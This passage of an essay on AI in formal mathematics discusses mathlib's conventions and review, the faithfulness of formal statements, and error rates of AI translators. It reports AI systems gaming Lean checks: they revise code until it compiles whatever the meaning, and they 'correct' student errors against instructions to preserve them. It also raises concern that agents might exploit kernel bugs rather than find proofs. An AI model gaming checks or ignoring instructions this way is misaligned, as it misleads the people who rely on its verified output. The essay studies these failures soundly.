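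But Klowden and Tao do not conclude that people have something machines must lack. They prefer what they call a Copernican view, in which people accept that human and artificial intelligence belong to one category and still put human interests first. Astronomers gave up the idea that the Earth was the centre of the universe, and people went on caring more about the Earth than about other planets. This view keeps the authority claim and gives up the ability claim as a matter of principle. Klowden and Tao prefer it to three other positions people could retreat to if AI matched experts at everything. Saying that mathematics is only symbol manipulation gives no guidance on what to teach or work on. Granting human minds an ineffable special status means watching the list of special abilities shrink. Declaring human thinking obsolete risks leaving people unable to monitor the machines.

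In March 2026 Klowden and Tao still thought that a fully autonomous AI could not resolve deep conjectures. That assessment was out of date within months, but this doesn't weaken the Copernican argument, which was about a future in which such limits were gone.

Jeremy Avigad is closer to the learning view. He works on mathematical language and directs an American institute that promotes computer-aided reasoning, and he told his colleagues in the same month that AI would soon prove theorems better than they could. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) sees AI moving towards insight and intuition as well. He agrees with Braverman that it is up to people to decide how to use the technology, but he is less comfortable with the comparison to the arts. Professional chess has survived chess engines, but nobody makes children play chess from kindergarten to high school, and music and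 art struggle for support. He writes that mathematicians will struggle too if enjoyment is the best reason they can give for teaching their subject.

Avigad also describes a project in which the formal proof itself was a by-product. In 2024 a student, Sidharth Hariharan, began working with Maryna Viazovska to formalize her proof that a certain arrangement of spheres in eight dimensions is the densest possible. Others joined, and volunteers and AI companies contributed. Then one of the companies, Math Inc., stopped communicating with the others and completed the formal proof with its own AI agent, which dismayed the project's leaders. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so Avigad considers the formalization on its own "close to worthless". The participants had wanted to understand the proof better and to build a library that others could use, and they feared that nobody would tidy up the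 AI's long-winded code once the proof was finished. The company has since agreed to share the credit and help improve the code. Avigad returned to the theme in September with *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), which argues that the successes of AI provers obscure a broader vision of what AI can do for mathematics.

### Where the views part

With the question of authority set aside, the three views make different predictions about five questions of fact.

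1. How much of mathematical convention can people actually write down? On the convention view, a large formal library should leave its reviewers less and less to decide by feel. If the choice of definitions and of the right level of generality still takes experienced people, something more than unspoken convention was involved.

2. Can anyone make sure that a formal statement says what its author meant? Klowden and Tao give the example of a machine that counts 0 as a natural number and duly "refutes" Fermat's Last Theorem, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Kontorovich's trust in formal proofs depends on catching such slips. They are easy to fix once somebody has noticed them, so the dispute is over whether noticing them takes a person who already knows what the theorem should say.

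3. How did machines learn to find proofs? The learning view needs their skill to come from records and scored attempts. If the successes turned out to depend on experts who broke up the problems and steered the search, then apprenticeship would have come back in through the side door.

4. Does a checked proof give people understanding? Thurston, Bessis, and De Toffoli and Duede lead one to expect machine proofs that settle a question and teach very little. Against that, mathematicians may be able to digest such proofs much as they digest difficult human ones, perhaps with a machine's help.

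5. Can a machine learn to choose good problems and concepts? Here the records are thin and the verdicts come late, so this is where the learning view is most exposed. It is also where the claim that machines cannot judge what matters could turn out to be false.

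## What mathlib has made explicit and what its reviewers still decide

In February 2023 the logician Andrej Bauer spoke to a workshop of mathematicians in Los Angeles about "invisible" mathematics, the unspoken habits that let them understand one another's writing. Bauer (2023), in *Formalizing invisible mathematics*, starts from a sentence that gives no mathematician any trouble:

If f is linear then f(2·x + y) = 2·f(x) + f(y).

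The sentence leaves a lot unstated. The map f goes from a vector space U to a vector space V, both over the same field K, and x and y are any vectors in U. The plus sign on the left adds vectors in U, and the one on the right adds vectors in V. Bauer restores these details one at a time, until every operation has a subscript and the sentence is much harder to read.

A proof assistant fills in the same information by elaboration. Bauer pairs four habits of human readers with the software techniques that reproduce them.

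| What a reader does | Device | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves something open until later | Existential variable | In 0 = f(x), the 0 could belong to any vector space. The program puts in a blank and fills it after reading f(x). |
| Guesses what a letter ranges over | Type inference | Since f acts on vectors in U, the x in f(x) must be a vector in U. |
| Passes from one object to a closely related one | Implicit coercion | A vector space U is a set together with some operations. "x is in U" means that x is in the set. |
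| Reads a symbol as the context requires | Notational scope | The 2 in 2·x is an element of K, not a natural number. |

Bauer notes that students pick up these habits by observation and imitation, and that mathematicians rarely talk about them. The habits were tacit, but not very hard to state. Computer scientists worked out the rules because they had met similar problems when designing programming languages. Mathematicians had little reason to do so while all their readers were human.

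To work out which structure a symbol belongs to, mathlib uses *type classes*, which amount to a searchable database of facts such as "the real numbers form a field". *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) compares this with a library for the proof assistant Rocq, whose developers got the same result from a different mechanism. Since both mechanisms work, the success of either one does not show that mathematicians follow the same rules in their heads.

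Some habits still have no good formal counterpart. Suppose one paper defines a monoid as a set with an associative operation for which a neutral element exists, while another makes the neutral element a named part of the structure. Any mathematician would use a theorem from the first paper in the second without a thought. Bauer asks what justifies this, and he knows of no satisfactory general answer. Formalizers avoid the problem by building large libraries with shared definitions, but it returns when someone wants to combine two libraries. Bauer asks on his blog, Mathematics and Computation, whether the existing devices are only a collection of tricks or could become a proper mathematical theory.

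### Tactics and linters

To prove x ≤ 3 from x + y ≤ 4 and x − y ≤ 2, a student has to notice that adding the two assumptions gives 2x ≤ 6. The tactic `linarith` assumes the opposite, x > 3, and looks for multiples of the known inequalities that add up to a contradiction. The tactic `ring` proves an equation by rewriting both sides in one standard form and comparing them. People wrote both procedures, and a patient person could carry them out by hand.

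Neither procedure describes what a good algebraist does. She may see at a glance that an expression is a difference of two squares, whereas `ring` multiplies everything out. Thornton's point about the robot cyclist also applies here.

*Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis, 2020) reports that contributors had marked more than 7,000 equations for the simplifier, `simp`. It applies each equation in only one direction, turning 0 + x into x but never the reverse. If contributors marked both a = b and b = a, `simp` would rewrite back and forth for ever.

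Other mistakes are harder to see. Suppose someone marks the equation f(0 + x) = g(x) for `simp` to use. The equation is true and Lean accepts it, but `simp` will never use it. Because `simp` works from the inside out, it replaces 0 + x with x before it gets to f, so it never finds a match for the left-hand side. Van Doorn and his coauthors therefore wrote a *linter*, a program that searches code for likely mistakes that Lean allows. Its first version found more than a hundred such equations in mathlib.

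Linters automate advice that an experienced user would otherwise have to keep repeating. Some enforce pure convention. For example, mathlib's contributors state theorems with < rather than >, because some of the automation does not recognize that b > a means the same as a < b. Others catch mathematical oversights. If a proof never uses one of its assumptions, a linter flags that assumption, and the author learns that the theorem is more general than she thought.

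*Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 mathlib had 26 linters that check each command as the user writes it, and that its contributors also used linters from the libraries it builds on. One of the newer linters enforces a rule that people probably learn only from bad experiences. If a proof calls `simp` and then a command that needs the formula in one exact form, the proof can break when someone elsewhere marks a new equation for `simp` to use, because `simp` may then simplify the formula further. The linter warns against calling `simp` before such a command. A prototype linter addresses the common surprise that Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers, because they have no negatives.

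Van Doorn and colleagues could not write a linter rule for everything they knew. When Lean searches its database for a fact about some structure, the order in which it tries the entries affects how long the search takes. They wanted Lean to start with the entries that are useful most often and those that fail quickly, but these are often different entries. They had no method for finding the best order. They did know that Lean should leave until last the facts it can always try, such as "every commutative group is a group", so they wrote a linter for that and left most other entries at a default setting.

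People wrote all of these rules without machine learning, so the convention view is right about a considerable part of mathematical practice. It is less clearly right about the conventions experts rely on in more advanced work.

### Grothendieck's equals sign

Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry, often wrote "=" between objects that are not equal. In *Grothendieck's use of equality* (2024), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, finds that experts followed his convention successfully for sixty years while explaining it incorrectly.

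Take the integers and allow division by 2, which adds fractions such as 3/2 and 5/8. Then allow division by 3 as well. One could also allow division by 6 in a single step, and the resulting fractions would be the same. Algebraists do this with any commutative ring R and any elements f and g of it, and they write

R[1/f][1/g] = R[1/fg].

But one standard construction defines a fraction as a class of numerator-denominator pairs. The numerators come from R in the ring on the right, but are themselves fractions in the ring on the left. The two rings match in exactly one way that respects R, but they are different sets.

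In 2018 Chris Hughes, then a first-year undergraduate, proved a standard lemma about such rings in Lean. Buzzard wanted to use the lemma, which came from the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry, to prove one of the first theorems about schemes, the spaces of Grothendieck's geometry. He couldn't apply it in Lean because Hughes had proved it for R[1/fg] and Buzzard needed it for R[1/f][1/g].

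Buzzard first carried the result across by using the match between the rings, which is arguably what a lecturer does in her head. This took many tedious lemmas that were useful for nothing else. He also ran into an unexpected difficulty, because the match is unique only among maps that preserve both addition and multiplication, and one map in the lemma preserves only addition. He had to write that map as the difference of two better-behaved ones.

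A year later Ramon Fernández Mir, a master's student, found a cleaner way by following a suggestion from Neil Strickland. Let S be the set of elements one wants to divide by, and let φ be the map from R to the new ring A. Strickland's description requires that

- φ(s) has an inverse for every s in S;
- every element of A equals φ(r)/φ(s) for some r in R and s in S;
- φ(r) = 0 exactly when rs = 0 for some s in S.

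Both R[1/f][1/g] and R[1/fg] satisfy these conditions for the same S, so a lemma that assumes only the conditions applies to both. The usual textbook description, which refers to maps from R into every other commutative ring, is so awkward to use that authors fall back on the explicit construction with pairs even to find out which elements of R become 0. Strickland's conditions do not appear in the published proof of the theorem, and Buzzard calls them, in a sense, new mathematics.

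Mathematicians defend their use of "=" as harmless by saying that one can develop the theory of such an object from its defining property alone, that two objects with the same defining property may count as equal, and that any two "canonically" isomorphic objects may also count as equal. Buzzard argues that the first claim is false, the second dangerous and the third meaningless, since nobody has defined "canonical". The word appears hundreds of times in the first volume of Grothendieck's treatise without a definition. John Conway reportedly joked that a map is canonical if you and the person in the next office both write down the same one. That test fails in class field theory, a part of number theory where mathematicians use two "canonical" isomorphisms that differ by an inversion. Each group of specialists prefers the one that gives it fewer minus signs.

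Yet Buzzard does not believe that the convention hides any errors in algebraic geometry, and he could fill every gap he knew of. Like Polanyi's cyclist, who stays upright but gives the wrong explanation of how, the experts could do the mathematics without correctly describing what they were doing.

This is only partly a success for the convention view. Someone had to invent a better description and try it out, because the experts would have answered even patient questioning with one of the three unsatisfactory claims. Anyone could then read the new description in three lines and use it. Mathematicians still lack a general rule for when they may safely treat different things as the same. Bauer thinks that Vladimir Voevodsky's *univalence axiom*, under which equivalent objects count as equal, makes the idea precise. Buzzard disagrees, because equality in that system can hold in more than one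 way, unlike Grothendieck's.

### How a definition gets chosen

Strickland's suggestion replaced a correct description with one that was easier to use. Choices like this come up throughout a formal library. Gusakov, Nelson and Watt (2025), in *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, consider them the hardest part of the work. People usually settle on a definition by trial and error. They write one, prove standard theorems about it to see where it causes trouble, and then change it.

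Mathlib's definitions of a graph show how long this can take. A graph consists of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. The first definition, from around 2020, used a type V, whose elements were the vertices, and a symmetric relation specifying which vertices were adjacent. No vertex could be adjacent to itself. This definition is correct, and it followed a pattern that already worked well in algebra.

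The trouble began with subgraphs, each of which came with the set of vertices it used from V. To apply a theorem about graphs to a subgraph, users had to turn that set into a new type. A vertex of the subgraph then had a different type from the same vertex in the original graph, so every argument that mentioned both needed conversions between them. Algebraists have the same problem with subgroups, but it seldom bothers them, whereas graph theorists delete vertices and contract edges all the time, and each of these operations created another type and more conversions.

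The definition of directed graphs that contributors added in 2024 had the same weakness. The solution was to make the vertices a set inside some larger type, so that deleting a vertex shrinks the set without changing the type. This idea came from work on *matroids*, structures that generalize linear independence, where people also delete elements constantly. But whenever a proof mentions an edge, the user or a tactic has to show that its ends belong to the set. Gusakov and colleagues think the solution is worth the extra work.

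By May 2025 mathlib had a new definition along these lines. It treats edges the same way as vertices and allows several edges between the same two vertices, which matroid theory needs. How to include hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two vertices, was still undecided.

The kernel accepted the 2020 definition as readily as the 2025 one, and people learned which was better only by proving theorems for several years. Gusakov and colleagues write that it is difficult to give a set of rules for formalizing definitions. They advise starting with some definition, expecting to rewrite it often, and thinking early about how it might generalize. They regard the first attempt at graphs as a necessary step towards the better one rather than a blunder.

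The new definition closely resembles one written decades earlier for HOL, another proof assistant, although the people who added it to mathlib reached it independently. Graph theorists seem to need this kind of definition, so the choice was probably not just a matter of taste. There is now a rule of thumb that sets inside a larger type work better wherever proofs keep deleting things. But people found that rule by working with a definition that broke it, and another field may need a different rule. Deciding which new concepts deserve a definition takes another kind of judgement.

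### Mathlib's reviewers

Reviewers make decisions of this kind for mathlib every day. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page lists 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems by 588 contributors. The library had 1.9 million lines of code in 2025 and about 2.3 million by the middle of 2026. An experienced person has to approve every change, even though Lean has already checked the proofs. Baanen and colleagues explain that there are usually several designs, some enormously easier to use than others, and that choosing among them takes expert knowledge.

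Anyone may comment on a proposed change. People who have written useful reviews can recommend it, and one of about 30 maintainers makes the final decision. When Baanen and colleagues wrote, about 1,500 proposals were open. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* put the number at just under 2,000 in September 2025. Many of the people who handle this queue are volunteers with teaching and other duties.

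Some of what reviewers know is in written guidelines on style, naming, documentation and what to look for. They learn more in regular meetings, where experienced reviewers and newcomers go through code together, and contributors learn from comments on their own proposals. This is apprenticeship, although much of it happens online. The maintainers are trying to rely on it less. They treat unwritten policy as a kind of debt and keep a public list where anyone can add things that need to be written down or tidied up.

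Mathlib has no formal description of what belongs in it, according to its contribution guide. The guide instead offers questions for contributors to ask themselves, such as whether mathematics departments usually teach the material and whether any of the maintainers are interested in it. Inspecting the code cannot answer the second question, because the answer depends on who the maintainers are. In this respect mathlib's standard is a bit like that of Collins's baker, whose loaf is good enough only if it suits the people who eat it.

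The guide allows code written by AI, but contributors have to explain which tools they used and how, and they must understand and vouch for everything they submit. It warned that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell short "by a large margin" of mathlib's standards for generality, fit with the rest of the library and ease of maintenance. Anyone who wanted to help without learning Lean would make more work for the maintainers than the contribution was worth. AI systems have improved a great deal since March, but they have also begun to produce formal mathematics much faster than anyone can review it.

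### The Stacks Project in two parts

Anthropic's Claude wrote the 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In October seven Lean experts, including Buzzard, described the proof as impressive but probably of little lasting value. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, value a formal version of an established theorem only for the further mathematics people can do with it. They also report that the original sphere-packing team tried to clean up the code that Math Inc.'s AI agent had written, found this more trouble than it was worth, and threw the code away. The team is now writing the eight-dimensional part properly, with plenty of help from AI.

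The Stacks Project is harder to dismiss, because it exists to be reused. On 4 November 2026 the company Axiom released a Lean version of all of it. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* reports that the text is about 7,500 pages long and that the code runs to some 16 million lines, roughly seven times the length of mathlib. Swarms of AI agents translated the text, proved the theorems and fitted the results together.

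The agents started from an unusually explicit text, in which people had already written down a great deal of convention. Much of the working knowledge of algebraic geometry used to be folklore that advisers passed on to their students. Johan de Jong of Columbia University began the text in 2005 to collect the foundations in one place, and hundreds of mathematicians have contributed since. Every theorem comes with a proof and all its assumptions, and each step refers by a permanent tag to the results it uses.

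They had not written all of it down. The lemma that gave Buzzard so much trouble is in the Stacks Project, but the version stated there is, strictly speaking, too weak for how the text uses it. The agents must have got past many such gaps, or Lean would have rejected their proofs. We can't tell from Lean's acceptance whether they found neat descriptions like Strickland's or piled up thousands of single-use lemmas, as Buzzard did at first.

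Axiom keeps the library in two parts. `StacksCore` contains code that a person has compared with the original text and brought up to mathlib's standards, while `StacksFrontier` contains code that AI agents wrote and nobody has yet reviewed in this way. Lean has checked every proof in both. To move code from `StacksFrontier` to `StacksCore`, a volunteer claims it, reviews it and submits the result to the maintainers. Axiom hopes much of the code will eventually go into mathlib.

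One reason for the division is that an agent may have mistranslated a statement, which Lean cannot detect. The other, which would remain even if every translation were right, is that people who build on a definition inherit its faults, and each theorem they add makes it harder to replace. If mathlib's first graph definition had come with a million lines of theorems about it, changing course in 2025 would have been much harder. Keeping the unreviewed code separate lets people use it while knowing that its definitions may change.

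According to a post by 知识引力场 (2026) on the Chinese portal Sina, *AI写出1600万行数学代码*, people have closely examined only about 0.2% of the 16 million lines of mathematical code written by AI, or roughly 32,000 lines.

Two mathlib maintainers, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, have proposed going further in the same direction with a "merely true" library. According to *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by the blogger thequantummilkman, it would accept AI-written results without regard to duplication, generality or documentation. This would take some of the pressure off mathlib's reviewers, and users would know that the library guaranteed only correctness.

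### Handing review to AI

Avigad and colleagues expect that most of mathematics could be formalized within three years. A few dozen maintainers cannot read that much code, so someone has to tell other people or machines what to look for.

Mathlib's community has begun to make its values explicit, in a document from which the October post draws ten values for formal libraries. Alonso (2026) lists them in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*. They include avoiding duplication, generalizing theorems, reviewing in public and refusing bad code even when it comes with a promise to fix it later. These values are sensible, but they are maxims in Polanyi's sense, and applying them takes skill. Someone following "generalize theorems" still has to judge whether mathlib's definition of a graph should cover hypergraphs.

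Tau Ceti, a Lean library that builds on mathlib, has gone much further. AI systems both write and review its code. People write the roadmaps that determine what goes into it. They also write a public rubric for the AI reviewers, revise it as the project develops, and keep an archive of the AI reviews so that anyone can evaluate them.

If mathlib's maintainers came to trust reviews like these and stopped rereading the code, that would be better evidence that reviewing can be learned from records than that anyone had stated the maintainers' standards in a rubric. Unlike a linter, which only applies its rules, a language model given a rubric also uses what it has learned from a vast amount of text and code to judge when a lemma is too specific or when two definitions are close enough to count as duplicates.

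Researchers could separate the two by giving the model the same code without the rubric. If its verdicts hardly changed, the rubric had little effect on them. They could also give the rubric to a careful programmer who knows Lean but has never worked on a mathematical library. If she agreed with the maintainers about as often as they agree with one another, most of the standard would be in the document. If people rarely had to revise the rubric as the library moved into new fields, that would support the convention view, whereas having to add clauses for every field would suggest that they were still discovering their standards.

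The maintainers' acceptance of an AI's verdicts would need checking too, because with 2,000 proposals waiting, they might accept them out of exhaustion. A fair comparison would have the maintainers judge a random sample without knowing what the AI had decided. Even then, both could agree and be wrong. Mathlib's reviewers accepted the first definition of a graph, and its main weakness became clear only after people had used it. The best test would therefore be to spend several years tracking the definitions accepted by AI reviewers and those accepted by people, and to count how many in each group have to be replaced after use.

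## Whether a formal statement says what was meant

The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, so people must check separately whether that statement is *faithful*, meaning that it expresses what its author meant. Unfaithful statements usually compile, and many look right at a glance but turn out on closer reading to be false, trivially true, or about something slightly different.

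### Conventions that change the meaning

Some of the trouble comes from Lean's rule that a function must return a value on every input of the right type. That is why subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, and why dividing by zero also gives zero. People who know these conventions find them convenient, because they can write a fraction without first proving that its denominator isn't zero. But the familiar law

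(a − b) + b = a

is false for Lean's natural numbers. If a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 0 + 3, which is 3. The same convention can also make a theorem empty. If a theorem about a natural number n begins "if n − 5 < 0", it is true whatever comes next, because n − 5 is never below zero.

Real examples are harder to spot. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) reproduces an attempt to translate an exercise about a prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. A number a is a primitive root modulo p if its powers leave every nonzero remainder on division by p. For example, 2 is a primitive root modulo 5, because 2, 4, 8 and 16 leave the remainders 2, 4, 3 and 1. The exercise asks for a proof that a is a primitive root exactly when −a is. Slightly shortened, the attempt looks like this:

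```
example (p a : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p % 4 = 1) :
    IsPrimitiveRoot a p ↔ IsPrimitiveRoot (p - a) p := sorry
```

Since a is a natural number here, the translator could not write −a and used p − a instead. That works only when a is no larger than p. If p = 5 and a = 7, then a leaves remainder 2 and is a primitive root, but Lean evaluates 5 − 7 as 0, which is not a primitive root, so this error alone would make the formal statement false.

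The statement also misuses mathlib's `IsPrimitiveRoot a p`, which hides the earlier mistake. The term means that a to the power p equals 1 and that no smaller positive power of a does, with no reference to remainders. No natural number has this property when p is prime, so both sides of the "if and only if" are always false and the statement is true. An AI prover could prove it in a few lines without any number theory. A number theorist who didn't know mathlib would probably assume from the name that it meant a primitive root modulo p.

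### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, to solve a problem that Paul Erdős had published in 1997. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* gives the formal statements. The problem starts with several different whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of the chosen numbers, with each power of each number used at most once. For example, 5 is 4 + 1.

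The answer is yes, and the proof is short. Suppose the powers are listed in increasing order and the next one is N. For each base d, the powers of d already listed add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). Summing over all the bases gives at least N − 1. So if the listed powers can make every number up to their total, adding N to the list leaves no gap. Repeating the argument covers every number.

Erdős had published a harder version with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li in 1996. It requires that the bases have no common factor, and it allows only powers from dᵏ upwards, for some k of at least 1. This excludes the number 1, so powers of 3, 4 and 7 cannot add up to 5, and the short argument fails at the start. In May 2026 Google DeepMind's collection still listed this version as a conjecture.

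Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, explained the difference in the thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), in the Zulip Chat Archive. He confirmed that Aristotle had solved a problem Erdős did pose, in two fairly obscure collections, and speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it. The Lean statement therefore matched the 1997 text, so comparing the two would not have revealed any mistake Erdős made in writing the problem.

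The proof assistant community was alert to this kind of problem. Before Bloom commented, Kevin Buzzard had asked in the same thread for somebody who cared about Erdős problems to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". The proof's shortness was only a weak clue that the statement might not match the intended problem, because Bloom doubted that many people had ever seriously tried the problem.

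### Buzzard's four questions

A year later OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, many of them with Lean code. In response, Buzzard's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, listed four questions to ask about any Lean repository, especially one written by AI. In short:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
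4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Anyone with a big enough computer can check whether a formal proof compiles. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The third question matters because a repository of millions of lines can change what a word in the theorem means. If an AI system has redefined "prime" somewhere in those lines, a theorem about primes may be trivial. To rule this out, someone writes a short file that states the theorem using only mathlib's definitions, and a program called a comparator tests whether the repository proves exactly that statement. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Buzzard recommends the comparator for the third question and its "paranoid" mode for the fourth.

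The fourth question became more pressing in 2026, when AI models proved very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, `lake check`, that rechecks a whole development with the official kernel, and a stricter mode that adds four more kernels. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, together with a proof that everything it accepts is true in a model of set theory. Joachim Breitner, who supervised that work, started it partly because people worried that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he says he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked to.

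No tool can check whether a formal statement says what was meant. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI translations of research papers, carries a notice that the kernel has checked the code but that people still need to verify whether the statements are faithful. Sometimes the mismatch is obvious on inspection. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the same paper.

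Reading a statement is hardest when it needs concepts that mathlib lacks. One proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code. In November Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists every building block of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, the AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional ones on the list.

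Checking such definitions requires knowing both Lean's conventions and the mathematics, and few people know both. This is much easier when experts have already vetted the statement in mathlib, as they had for the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they answered all four questions within about a day of the proof's release.

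### A written proof and its Lean counterpart

Even when the formal theorem says what was meant, the Lean proof may not follow the written one. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September 2026. Cook (2026) reported the next day, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, that OpenAI had released a Lean proof alongside it. Villatoro (2026) points out in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean* that the result concerns the version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. It shows that a solution can "blow up", meaning that it stops being smooth after a finite time.

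In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared intermediate results in OpenAI's paper with the closest theorems in the Lean code. They also asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies, and then checked two of the results by hand.

One mismatch concerns a function φ whose derivative in a fixed direction is a given function F. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of φ using m + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean theorem requires m + 5, so Lean has checked a weaker estimate. Both arguments break F into waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers, and add up a bound for each wave. The terms shrink like 1/|k|³ in the paper and like 1/|k|⁴ in Lean. Both sums converge, so the mismatch is no reason to think the paper's estimate is wrong.

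The other mismatch is in an estimate about pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference changes from place to place, and neither bound obviously implies the other. The paper's proof cites a known theorem about *Riesz transforms*, operations that help recover the pressure from the velocity, while the Lean proof is less direct but needs only an easier fact about them.

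The Lean result still stands, because the kernel checked a complete argument for the final theorem that does not depend on OpenAI's written lemmas. Bastounis and colleagues accept this. They object to treating the Lean code as a certificate for the paper, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

They trace the mismatches to the way AI systems translate proofs. A system revises its code until Lean accepts it, and an accepted proof counts as a success even if it differs from the original argument. In a small test, they gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the model returned a correct Lean proof based on the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

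*LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, measured how often this happens. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 of these 40 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a transpose and so multiplying matrices whose sizes didn't match. Lean would not accept the step as written, so the system corrected it, despite instructions to preserve mistakes. A teacher who relied on such a translation would have missed the student's error.

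Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate every text faithfully. A textbook might define n as the smallest number for which some equation has no solution, and then use 1/(n + 1) in a calculation. If the equation always has a solution, no such n exists and the text makes no sense. But Lean's operation for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so the calculation still works in Lean. They show that deciding whether such an n exists is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to predict whether a program will ever stop.

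This example illustrates a hidden assumption well, but it is weaker as an argument about the limits of AI, because nobody has reason to think that people can decide every such case either. A careful translator could also require a proof that n exists before using n, and mark the existence claim as unproved if there is no proof.

### How often translations go wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested AI systems on translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. One system, an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search mathlib and read Lean's error messages, produced code that compiled for 198 statements, but two AI judges rejected 67 of those translations. Human reviewers confirmed by majority that 54 of the 67 were wrong, which is more than a quarter of the translations that compiled. The reviewers' majority verdicts on a sample from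 another system, Aristotle, imply that 6 of its 53 compiling translations were unfaithful.

Lean's error messages led GPT-5.2 to produce more acceptable translations, but also more that compiled and failed the judges. Without any tools, it produced 45 acceptable translations and 9 that compiled but failed. With Lean's feedback alone, it produced 127 and 76. Much of the feedback's effect was to help the model write something Lean would accept, whether or not the translation was right.

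Newer models did far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with no tools and a single attempt, produced compiling code for about 95% of the statements. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 54 of their translations, but a closer review by two newer models attributed only 4 of the rejections to translation errors. That review tends to miss about one error in six, and nobody reviewed the translations the judge accepted. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The true error rate on this material could be 1% or several times that.

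As translators improve, the remaining errors get harder to find. Zhang and colleagues consider a judge that rejects a tenth of faithful translations and accepts a tenth of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of those the judge rejects are in fact unfaithful. If only 1% are unfaithful, that figure drops to 8%, and people who review the rejections will spend most of their time on false alarms.

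People also disagree about whether a formal statement matches the original. One textbook statement says that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets these conditions without containing the identity, which makes the Lean translation false. The three reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

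Results outside this benchmark vary widely. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who looked at a book for which Meta had claimed a 56% success rate and could not find a statement without a fatal error. *M2F* (2026) reports that its developers checked every textbook statement they used as a proof target against its source and found none that needed changing.

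Error rates also depend on which statements a prover manages to prove. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), a small AI prover worked on Lean versions of competition problems. Of the statements it proved from a fairly easy collection, an automatic check flagged about 10% as unfaithful. For problems from AIME, a much harder American competition, the check flagged 75% for 2024 and 88% for 2025. The prover was too weak for most of the real problems, so most of what it proved had become easier in translation. A collection of "solved" problems can therefore contain a much larger share of unfaithful statements than the collection it came from.

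### Testing a definition by its consequences

Philosophers approach this problem by asking what it means for a formal proof to correspond to a written one. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, require that the formal theorem adequately *represent* the informal one and that the formal proof *track* the steps of the written argument. In these terms, Bastounis and colleagues found that OpenAI's proof failed to track, while the translation about primitive roots failed to represent.

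DeDeo and Duede think representation is usually easier to judge, because formal projects break an argument into many small statements that a person can read. Their example is a theorem by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao. The paper has 17 labelled results, and the Lean version has at least 910 declarations. The reasoning behind each formal statement may still be opaque, because a powerful tactic can prove a step in a way nobody would recognize. They conclude that mathematicians can gather evidence that two proofs correspond, but cannot deduce that they do.

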